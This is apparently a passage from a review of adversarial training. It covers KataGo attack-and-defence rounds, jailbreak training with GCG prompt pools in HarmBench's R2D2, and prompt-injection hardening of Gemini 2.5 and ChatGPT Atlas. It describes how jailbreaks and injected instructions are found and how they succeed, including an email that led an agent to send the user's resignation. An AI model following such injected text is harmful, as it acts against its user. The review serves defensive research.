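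The rankings also differ. The hard images in Ge and colleagues' ranking include some that the network almost never classifies correctly under attack, and these resemble the images on which Liu and colleagues' network failed to learn. Margin selection mostly avoids such images because it gives low weight to images with large negative margins. So attacking images near the boundary and putting less emphasis on the hardest images can lead to some of the same choices.

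Much of the apparent benefit of careful selection may come from weak random baselines, which would make any selection rule look better than it is. Losch and colleagues found that attacking less than half of the images gave higher accuracy on unaltered images than full adversarial training, as one would expect. In both later selection papers, attacking a random 20% to 30% of the images gave lower accuracy instead, by more than seven points in Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs.

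Only two groups, Losch et al. and Ge et al., tested their image classifiers with AutoAttack. Losch et al. found no clear benefit from attacking the hardest training images instead of random ones, and Ge et al. got better results when they attacked the hardest images more gently.

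## The supply of successful attacks for language models and game players

PGD-10 can attack a CIFAR-10 image in ten gradient steps. Beating a Go program or misleading an email assistant requires searching for a strategy or text that works, which can take hundreds of days of computing. Training can use only the attacks that somebody has found. The nearest equivalent of the attackable share is the fraction of games or prompts on which a particular attacker succeeds. This fraction can be high for a new attacker even if it is low for every earlier one.

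### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to harden KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. People can easily learn to avoid this trap.

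The main experiment alternated between two kinds of training for nine rounds:

1. The defender played 82% of its games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, until its win rate levelled off.
2. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it won most games or reached a compute limit.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in "visits" to possible future positions. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%. Defenders also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because their training data still included games against them.

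Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the ninth defender. The attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and 42% when the defender used 65,536. Anyone who had tested the defender only against the attackers it had trained on would have expected it to lose a few percent of games.

Two other attackers, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% and 91% of games against the ninth defender at 512 visits. They won only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, so the training offered some protection. This result differs from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data gets worse.

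The table gives the cost of each round in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor.

| Round | Training the defender | Training the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The attacker that won 81% of games needed 1,401 GPU-days, about five times as many as all nine rounds of defence training. The paper describes attacks as needing little compute because this attacker used less than 5% of the defender's total, but that total includes the roughly 21,700 GPU-days of KataGo's original training.

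The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth attacker also beat those defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a mediocre strategy. As with guarded images, a failed attack may only mean that the search for an attack wasn't good enough.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that researchers therefore need more efficient ways to find attacks. Chen and colleagues worry about a different shortage, in which a fixed set of images contains too few that an attack can still flip. In Go, new attacks keep working, and the difficulty is the resources needed to find them.

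Poor generalisation may matter as much as the number of attacks. All nine attackers captured a ring of stones, and the rings differed in size, position and the group inside. A person who can beat one of these attackers can almost certainly beat them all. The defender had to learn each variation separately, so more attacks of this kind might only teach it more variations.

KataGo's developer had a similar experience with a different method, which starts a small fraction of training games from positions that arise in known attacks. After he added positions from two newer attackers, their win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker to the updated program, and the adapted attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

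### A stored pool of attack prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, an early method of adversarial training against jailbreaks. R2D2 uses an attack called GCG, which uses gradients to choose text that makes a harmful answer more likely. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with seven billion parameters, which is far too long to run it from scratch for every training batch.

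R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 training updates, it draws eight prompts at random, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. ATTA similarly saves image perturbations between epochs and periodically discards them.

The method doesn't check whether a prompt currently succeeds, but its loss has a similar effect. One term is

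$$-\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer the attack is aiming for. This term is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so prompts that have stopped working contribute little. Another term trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and a third trains it on ordinary conversations so that it remains useful.

The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr, a similar model trained without R2D2. PAIR and TAP are attacks in which another language model rewrites the request.

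| Attack | Success without R2D2 | Success with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the training attack | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 clearly did more than make the model resist GCG, since human-written jailbreaks also became much less successful. But it barely helped against TAP. The paper suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

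### Attack success by training round

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tracked attack success over successive rounds of adversarial training, with 1,000 examples in each round. Most of the models were classifiers with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, used for tasks such as deciding whether an email was spam. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute.

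Their success rate leaves out examples that the model misclassifies before the attack, but the attackable share includes them. For a model with 95% ordinary accuracy, a success rate of 20% corresponds to an attackable share of 24%, which is the 5% it already got wrong plus a fifth of the remaining 95%.

They also calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of examples as the defender trains for longer. For spam detection, the compute the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's at every model size. If it grew with the square root of the defender's compute, for instance, the attacker would need only twice as much when the defender used four times as much. The attacker's success rate therefore rises when both sides double their compute.

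Larger models were harder to attack after adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond the model sizes they tested.

### Training agents against prompt injection

An AI agent can read emails and web pages and act on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in those emails or pages, hoping the agent will follow them. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions.

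The developers generated varied conversations, searched for injected texts that made the model leak private information, and used the successful ones to produce many thousands more. For each successful attack, they generated a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection, then trained the model on these responses. They chose attacks that worked at the time, much as guided interpolation keeps only attackable images.

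Afterwards, they tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. They then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself, with these results:

| Search method | Task | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
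| Actor-critic | calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a drop of 47 percentage points, or just over half (the paper misstates it as about 47%). The developers write that without new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

TAP's 94.6% success on the calendar task seems to have depended more on new attack text than on an unfamiliar tool. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The old attacks also used tools that were absent from training, yet most of them failed. This comparison is imperfect because the two tests also used different tasks.

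The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The developers had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so the training may have helped more than the table shows. On the other hand, they used the same search methods for training and testing, and they say protection against unknown kinds of attack can't be quantified.

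In one test, a simple prompt warning not to reveal private information protected the model better than adversarial training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning would get in the way when a user wants the assistant to share private information.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training for the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

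One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". By December 2025, the company had given all Atlas users a version trained this way.

OpenAI reports no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the training helped, even against the attacks used in training. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Brave, a rival browser company, has similarly warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025).

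Both developers favour attacks that currently succeed, but neither reports testing whether this matters. They could test this by training one model on successful attacks and another on the same number of failed ones, with the same conversations and correct responses. If new attacks then worked equally well on both models, the benefit would have to come from something other than the supply of successful attacks.

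### Where the comparison with images fails

An attack on an image has a fixed perturbation limit, so there is a definite worst case even if PGD doesn't find it. Someone attacking through an email can write anything. Researchers can set a limit for an experiment, as Howe and colleagues did when they let GCG add ten tokens (words or parts of words), but real attackers don't have to follow it. Even ten tokens allow about $10^{47}$ combinations with a vocabulary of 50,000.

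Success can also be harder to determine. A program can check a classifier's answer against the label, but deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgement. HarmBench uses a trained language model for most of these judgements and counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the answer contains mistakes. Judging errors matter most when attacks rarely work. If 5% of attacks succeed and the judge catches them all but also flags 3% of the failures, the measured success rate is almost 8%.

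This problem doesn't affect every test. A Go game has a winner, and the Gemini tests checked whether the model had sent the private information to the attacker.

Language models also have no fixed set of possible prompts. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so "half are attackable" has a clear meaning there, but for a language model the result can depend heavily on which requests are chosen. Against the R2D2 model, GCG succeeded on none of HarmBench's standard requests but on 21% of those with additional context.

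The attacks may not be tailored to each example either. PGD computes a separate perturbation for every image, while each figure in the Gemini table is the success rate of a single injected text across many conversations. Different texts might work on the conversations where that one failed, so the fraction of conversations vulnerable to at least one attack may be higher than the table shows.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given fraction of games. Researchers can find only an upper limit on this amount, because a better search might need less compute. Reaching the 81% win rate in Go took 1,401 GPU-days, while TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find a text that succeeded in 53.6% of the Gemini email tests.
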